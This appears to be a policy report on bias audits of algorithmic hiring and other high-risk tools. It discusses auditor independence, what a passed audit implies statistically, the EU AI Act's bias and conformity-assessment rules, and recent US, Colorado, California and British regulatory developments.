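According to Ghanem and Al-Bander, the companies being audited pay for most third-party audits of algorithms. An auditor who depends on these fees has a reason to please the client and may do so without noticing. Brundage and colleagues warn of "rubber stamping", which they say occurred in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis. Evaluators whom a company does not pay also face pressure, because they may not get access to its next model if they publish an embarrassing finding.

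Public funding would weaken this dependence. A regulator could pay auditors from a common pool, financed by taxes or a levy on the industry. Brundage and colleagues think even a small levy could pay for many more audits. The regulator would have to decide which systems to examine first, and companies would pass some of the levy's cost on to customers. Public money also does not guarantee prompt publication, as the Home Office's long delay over its face recognition test showed.

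Having a regulator assign auditors would stop companies from shopping for a lenient one. If one auditor in five is lenient, a company that chooses freely can hire that auditor every time, but random assignment would give it a lenient auditor only a fifth of the time. However, an assigned auditor may lack the right expertise, since someone who understands credit models may know little about face recognition. Companies would also have to show confidential material to auditors they did not choose, so the regulator would need strict secrecy rules.

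Brundage and colleagues call for auditors to declare their financial ties, for standard contract terms, and for waiting periods when people move between auditing and the industry. Readers of the 2020 pymetrics audit could judge its independence because Wilson had published the contract. But disclosure doesn't remove an auditor's incentive to please the client, and long waiting periods would shrink an already small pool of specialists.

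Brundage and colleagues also consider having insurers pay for audits, because an insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk. The idea makes sense for accidents and security failures, which usually lead to claims, but is less convincing for hidden bias. A rejected applicant who never learns that software was involved will not sue, so the discrimination may cost the insurer nothing.

Accreditation would address competence as well as independence. Brundage and colleagues propose tiered certificates for auditors and a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation, modelled on the body that oversees the auditors of US public companies. New York has nothing similar. Such a body would need money and would have to recruit staff from the same small group of experts. Strict entry requirements could also favour large consultancies over universities and non-profits. To avoid this,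 a government could require accreditation only for legally required audits and leave everyone else free to investigate without it.

Brundage and colleagues do not recommend any one way of paying auditors, because they found little evidence on how well the alternatives work. Changing who pays would also leave other weaknesses unfixed. Ghanem and Al-Bander grade an audit from 0 to 3 on each of three criteria: who controls the auditor, whether any AI used in the audit shares components with the system under examination, and how easily someone could have altered the evidence. The lowest grade becomes the overall grade. An audit by someone whom a regulator appoints and pays could score 3 for independence from the company, but it would score 1 overall if its only evidence were logs that the company controls.

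## What regulators can conclude from an audit

When a hiring tool passes an audit, a regulator still has to judge how likely the tool is to be biased. That depends on how common bias is among such tools and how often the audit detects it, and regulators rarely know either. Often they will have no outside audit to read. The EU will let most providers of high-risk systems assess themselves, US federal agencies have retreated from enforcing disparate-impact rules, and Britain is trying to create an auditing profession but does not require companies to hire auditors.

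### How much a pass should reassure

Suppose a regulator oversees 1,000 hiring tools, of which 200 are biased, and audits wrongly fail 5% of the fair ones. These figures are illustrative, since nobody knows how many tools are biased.

| Share of biased tools the audit catches | Biased tools that pass | Fair tools that pass | Chance that a tool that passed is biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 140 | 760 | 15.6% |
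| 50% | 100 | 760 | 11.6% |
| 90% | 20 | 760 | 2.6% |

If 20% of tools are biased before any audit, a pass lowers the chance that a given tool is biased to about 12% when the audit catches half of the biased tools, and to under 3% when it catches nine in ten. Small audits catch fewer. If a tool selects 50% of men and 40% of women, a test on 100 of each would miss the gap about 70% of the time, so a pass from an audit that small should hardly change a regulator's mind.

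How likely a passing tool is to be biased also depends on the share of all tools that are biased. If half were, a tool that passed the weaker of the last two audits would still have a 34% chance of being biased, and one that passed the stronger would have about a 10% chance. These figures cover only the kind of bias the audit tested for, so passing a test for sex bias is no evidence about age bias.

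Regulators should also be careful about treating a failed audit as proof of bias. If an audit detects half of 200 biased tools and also fails 40 fair ones, then 40 of the 140 failures, almost three in ten, are mistakes. A sensible response to a failure is to order a larger test before banning the tool.

Companies can make a pass even less informative by commissioning two audits and publishing only the better one. If each audit catches half of the biased tools and the two audits' errors are independent, a biased tool has a 75% chance of passing at least one. The chance that a tool with a published pass is biased then rises from 12% to almost 16%. A regulator could prevent this by requiring companies to register each audit before it starts and report every result.

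Two passes are stronger evidence than one, provided the two auditors don't have the same blind spots. Ghanem and Al-Bander give a formula for this, developed for AI agents that audit other agents. If each of two reviewers misses a fault with probability p, and the correlation between their misses is ρ, then

P(both miss) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

If each auditor misses half of the biased tools (p = 0.5), two auditors will both miss a quarter of them when their misses are unrelated and half when they always miss the same ones. In the example of 1,000 tools, a tool that passes both audits has a 6.5% chance of being biased if the misses are unrelated. If the misses are identical, the chance is 11.6%, the same as after one audit. With a correlation of 0.5 between the misses, it is about 9%. Two auditors of a hiring tool could easily share misses, for instance if both used the same pooled data from the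 vendor.

These calculations all require the audit's detection rate. Ghanem and Al-Bander want audit reports to state that rate and the false alarm rate wherever someone has measured the auditor's performance. A regulator could measure both by giving auditors a set of tools with known biases, much as Goyal and colleagues did with their small classifiers. The results would probably overstate how well auditors perform on real tools, which may be biased in ways that nobody thought to include in the test.

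### What the EU tells providers to look for

The EU's AI Act puts most of its duties on the provider, which is the organisation that develops a system, or has it developed, and then sells it or puts it into service. A city that builds its own welfare model, as Amsterdam did, is both a provider and a deployer.

The main rule on bias is in the European Commission's *Article 10*, the official online text as amended in July 2026. Providers must examine the data they use to train, validate and test a high-risk system for biases that are likely to endanger health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. They must then take "appropriate measures" to detect, prevent and mitigate any they find. The data must be sufficiently representative of the people the system is meant to be used on, and must reflect the place and setting of that use.

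Some of these requirements relate directly to failures that outside researchers have found. Providers must consider their assumptions about what the data measure. This would have given the maker of the hospital risk score a reason to ask whether cost was a good measure of illness. The requirement that data reflect the setting in which a system will be used would have been relevant to pymetrics, which tested its models on past players from 191 countries and then used them on applicants for particular jobs.

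Article 10 of the EU AI Act does not specify a fairness measure, threshold or sample size. One provider could compare selection rates on 200 records and another could compare error rates on 200,000, and both could say they had examined their data for bias. The first examination might find few of the problems that the second would find.

Checking for racial bias usually requires data on race, which EU privacy law treats as a special category with extra protection, along with data on health, religion and some other matters. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, sets out when a provider may use such data to find and correct bias:

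- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- The provider limits reuse of the data and protects them with measures such as pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, and the provider documents that access.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
- The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if their retention period ends.
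- The provider records why it needed the data.

The original Act gave this permission only to providers of high-risk systems. The amendment extends it to deployers of those systems, and to providers and deployers of other AI, but does not require any of them to look for bias. According to the National Law Review, Europe's data protection authorities asked in January 2026 that such processing still be allowed only when "strictly necessary". The final text keeps that condition.

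The ban on access by other parties appears to stop a company from giving outside auditors the sensitive records. Auditors could still write tests for the company to run, as the journalists did in Amsterdam, but they would have to trust the results.

### Most providers will assess themselves

Before selling or using a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. For seven of the Act's eight areas of high-risk use, including hiring, education, credit and welfare, the European Commission's *Article 43* requires the provider to do the assessment itself, without an outside body.

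The eighth area is biometrics, which includes face recognition. A provider may assess its own biometric system only if it has fully applied harmonised standards, which are European technical standards that the Commission has accepted as matching the law, or the Commission's own substitute specifications where these exist. Otherwise it needs a notified body, an outside organisation that a national authority has approved. If police or immigration authorities will use the system, a public supervisory authority takes the notified body's place. Outside assessment of face recognition may therefore become less common as standards appear, because providers that fully apply them can choose to assess themselves.

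Even an outside assessment may show less than the audits of pymetrics or the hospital score did. The notified body examines the provider's quality management and technical documents, so it may review the provider's own bias tests without running new ones. The provider can also choose any notified body, so it can look for a lenient one.

Providers must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification. For systems that continue to learn in use, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications. This exception is practical because few companies could repeat the procedure at every update, but it means a tool's behaviour can come to differ somewhat from what the provider originally assessed.

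The Commission can require outside assessment in the other seven areas without a new act of Parliament and the Council. It must consider how well self-assessment works and whether there are enough notified bodies.

### Later deadlines and unfinished standards

The duties for the eight listed areas were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Shortly before that date, the amending regulation postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, it postponed the date from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The European Union attributed the delays to the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities, and to the extra costs companies would face without them. The permission to use sensitive data was not delayed, so providers can start looking for bias now.

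The Act will not cover every tool even in December 2027. A provider that has lawfully put a system on the market before then can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. A hiring vendor therefore has a reason to release its product early and avoid changing it. Retraining a biased model might even count as a significant change, in which case a vendor would take on new duties by fixing its tool.

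Standards are supposed to supply the detail the Act leaves out. The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for them in 2023, with a deadline of August 2025. By April 2025, expected completion had slipped to 2026, Euronews (2025) reported. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that a draft on quality management then failed its first vote and drew 1,288 comments.

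That draft became EN 18286, the first standard published in support of the Act. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced it in July. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission reviews each standard against the law before listing it in the EU's Official Journal. Once a standard is listed, regulators must presume that a provider who follows it meets the legal requirements it covers. Digital Policy Alert, a policy tracker, dates the listing of EN 18286 to 14 October 2026 in *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

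EN 18286 concerns an organisation's procedures. A provider could follow it carefully and still sell a biased tool. Similarly, pymetrics had a thorough review process, but its models still produced adverse impact in some jobs. After EN 18286 came out, Luxembourg's government portal Portail Qualité listed the standard on bias, prEN 18283, as still in development.

StandICT.eu's *prEN 18283 AI Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias* describes the bias standard broadly enough to cover both data and design choices. But it refers to bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer" as they specify the system. If the final text keeps this wording, these companies will have considerable influence over what counts as bias. *Standardised bias?* raises a more basic objection by questioning whether standards bodies have the legitimacy to settle matters of fundamental rights. Someone still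 has to choose a measure, however, and under the Act as written that will often be the provider.

Regulators will gain some powers to investigate for themselves. The Commission's AI Office can order companies to give it access to their systems, and may appoint outside auditors to help. Its authority over high-risk tools is mainly limited to those made by the same company or group as the general-purpose model they run on, and those that are part of the largest online platforms and search engines. It would not normally cover a small vendor that builds a hiring tool on another company's model. National equality bodies can also obtain a system's documentation through the authority that supervises the system, which must request it from the company if necessary. The equality bodies will learn little from this documentation if the company's tests were weak.

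### US regulators have less use for a failed audit

An April 2025 executive order directed US federal agencies to make disparate-impact enforcement a low priority. By the end of July 2026, the Justice Department had called the hiring guidelines unconstitutional, the health department had ended disparate-impact liability under Title VI, and new credit regulations had dropped the concept.

These changes affect what a federal agency can do with an audit, but not what the audit measures. In the Justice Department's view, an impact ratio of 0.6 might help show that an employer meant to discriminate, but would not be unlawful in itself. Lenders are also under less federal pressure to search for a less discriminatory model, as the Upstart monitors did. Audit results may still matter to states with their own laws, and in private lawsuits over hiring, because the Civil Rights Act continues to prohibit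 disparate impact. Massachusetts reached its settlement with the lender Earnest after the federal changes had begun.

Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have gone further than any other state's law. It would have required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and would have required annual impact assessments, but it never took effect. On 14 May 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which drops both the duty to prevent discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026) and the annual assessments (ArentFox Schiff, *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*).

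Colorado's new law applies when an automated tool "materially influences" an important decision about a person. It gives people certain rights and requires companies to disclose their use of such tools and keep records. Only the attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. The attorney general must also write the detailed disclosure rules by 1 January 2027, the day the law takes effect, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act*. A lawsuit by the AI company x.AI could still delay that date. The suit was pending when the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine published *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

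Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the repeal and replacement to growing concern about overregulation, including the Trump administration's attempts to override state AI laws and the EU's own delay. A rejected applicant in Colorado may now learn that software was involved, but the new law does not require anyone to calculate whether the software disadvantaged a group.

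California instead applies its existing discrimination law to automated hiring tools, under Civil Rights Council rules that took effect in October 2025. Employers must keep the related records for four years. The rules don't require a bias audit, but they make evidence of bias testing relevant in a discrimination case, including how good, recent and broad the testing was and what the employer did about the results. A court can therefore give little weight to a small or outdated test, and regulators should treat a passed audit in much the same way. Under separate state privacy rules, approved in September 2025, businesses have until January 2027 to start telling people about automated tools used for significant decisions.

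### Britain's plan for an auditing profession

Britain has concentrated on the supply of competent auditors. Its technology ministry, DSIT, published its plan, the *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, in September 2025. "Assurance" is broader than fairness auditing and covers any independent check that an AI system is trustworthy.

The ministry considered three ways to guarantee the quality of audits. According to the law firm Wiggin (2025), it decided that the market was too young for general rules on certifying audit firms and chose to develop the profession first. That caution is understandable, because a certificate based on poor criteria could protect established firms without improving their audits.

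techUK's *One year on*, a notice for an event in September 2026, lists the plan's four immediate actions: forming a consortium, writing a skills framework, mapping good practice on auditors' access to information, and setting up an innovation fund. The consortium now exists. BCS, the professional body for computing, chairs it. The National Physical Laboratory, which tested the police face recognition software, and the government's AI Security Institute lead the work on measurement and innovation, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI assurance roadmap takes its next step*.

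The consortium's plans include a voluntary code of ethics, according to BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*. It has yet to settle some basic questions, such as whether auditors should be certified or merely registered. BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* lists recommendations on the future of the profession among the work for the consortium's first year. The national accreditation body, UKAS, has formed a committee to define good practice in certifying organisations' AI management.

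The government also hopes for economic growth from the British assurance market, which it valued at £1.01 billion in 2024 and thinks could reach £18.8 billion by 2035. A large market would not by itself make passing an audit more informative, as New York's inconsistent audits show.

Government guidance could be more precise about independence. Ghanem and Al-Bander note that a 2026 British toolkit on AI risks in the public sector recommends testing by people "independent from the AI project team" without specifying how independent they should be. Under that wording, someone from another team in the same organization might qualify.

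### Whether to make outside audits compulsory

Regulators often can't gather the evidence themselves. New York's consumer protection agency lacked the expertise, and the pymetrics researchers needed records that only the vendor held. A mandate can force companies to produce such evidence. Wright et al. and Gerchick et al. documented the failures of New York's law, and both propose strengthening it rather than abandoning it. Galdón-Clavell, whose firm sells audits, argues for evaluating the whole hiring process continuously, because staff, applicants and software all change between yearly checks.

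A mandate that prescribed the method could also make results comparable. The EU has moved slightly away from this. Its 2026 amendments removed the Commission's power to impose a common template for providers' plans for monitoring their systems after sale, and replaced it with guidance and a voluntary template. This gives providers flexibility, but may make it harder for regulators to compare monitoring across companies.

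Deterrence is a weaker argument unless the regulator looks for violations. Suppose an audit costs $50,000. The theoretical maximum fine in New York for using one unaudited tool for a year is just under $550,000, so a company that cared only about money would pay for the audit if it thought the chance of that fine was above about 9%. As of 2025, researchers knew of no enforcement.

Cost has influenced lawmakers more than any other objection to audits, and the EU cited it when delaying its rules. The objection is strongest for small employers, whose audits would often cover too few applicants to detect even a serious gap between groups. Requiring vendors to pay for an audit of each product would spread the cost and produce larger samples, and the audit would report separate results for each job and employer with enough applicants.

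Compulsory audits can also give false reassurance. If all 1,000 tools in the earlier example had to undergo an audit that misses half of the biased ones, 100 biased tools would receive an official pass to show customers and courts. Ghanem and Al-Bander, who want much stricter standards of independence, concede that even a well-attested high grade is irrelevant if the audit is badly designed.

An audit required by law may also cover only what is easiest to measure. Galdón-Clavell cites a review of 791 measures used to evaluate AI, which found that most concern models and their outputs. A second review, of 341 audits, found recurring problems with their scope and their attention to the organisation using the system. New York's audits, for example, calculate ratios for a tool but need not track whether applicants receive job offers. Legislators could require broader audits, but checking how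 recruiters use a score takes more time and judgement than dividing one selection rate by another.

There is little evidence that fairness audits change regulators' decisions. The best-documented effects are on the organisations using the systems, as when Amsterdam ended its pilot after its own monitoring showed bias. British police leaders raised their face recognition threshold for only a month, and the data protection regulator could not intervene because it did not yet know of the laboratory's findings. In New York, the State Comptroller's audit led the city's agency to promise changes, but it examined the regulator rather than a hiring tool.

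A regulator could audit a random sample of the systems that providers have assessed themselves, which would be cheaper than auditing every system. Suppose it tests 100 hiring tools with an audit that catches 90% of biased tools and wrongly fails 5% of fair ones, and 22 fail. If b is the share of tools that are biased, then 0.90b + 0.05(1 − b) = 0.22, which gives b = 20%. With only 100 tools, the true share could plausibly be from about 10% to 30%, but that range would still help the regulator interpret a pass. It would also give the Commission some of the evidence it needs to decide whether self-assessment is good enough for hiring and credit.
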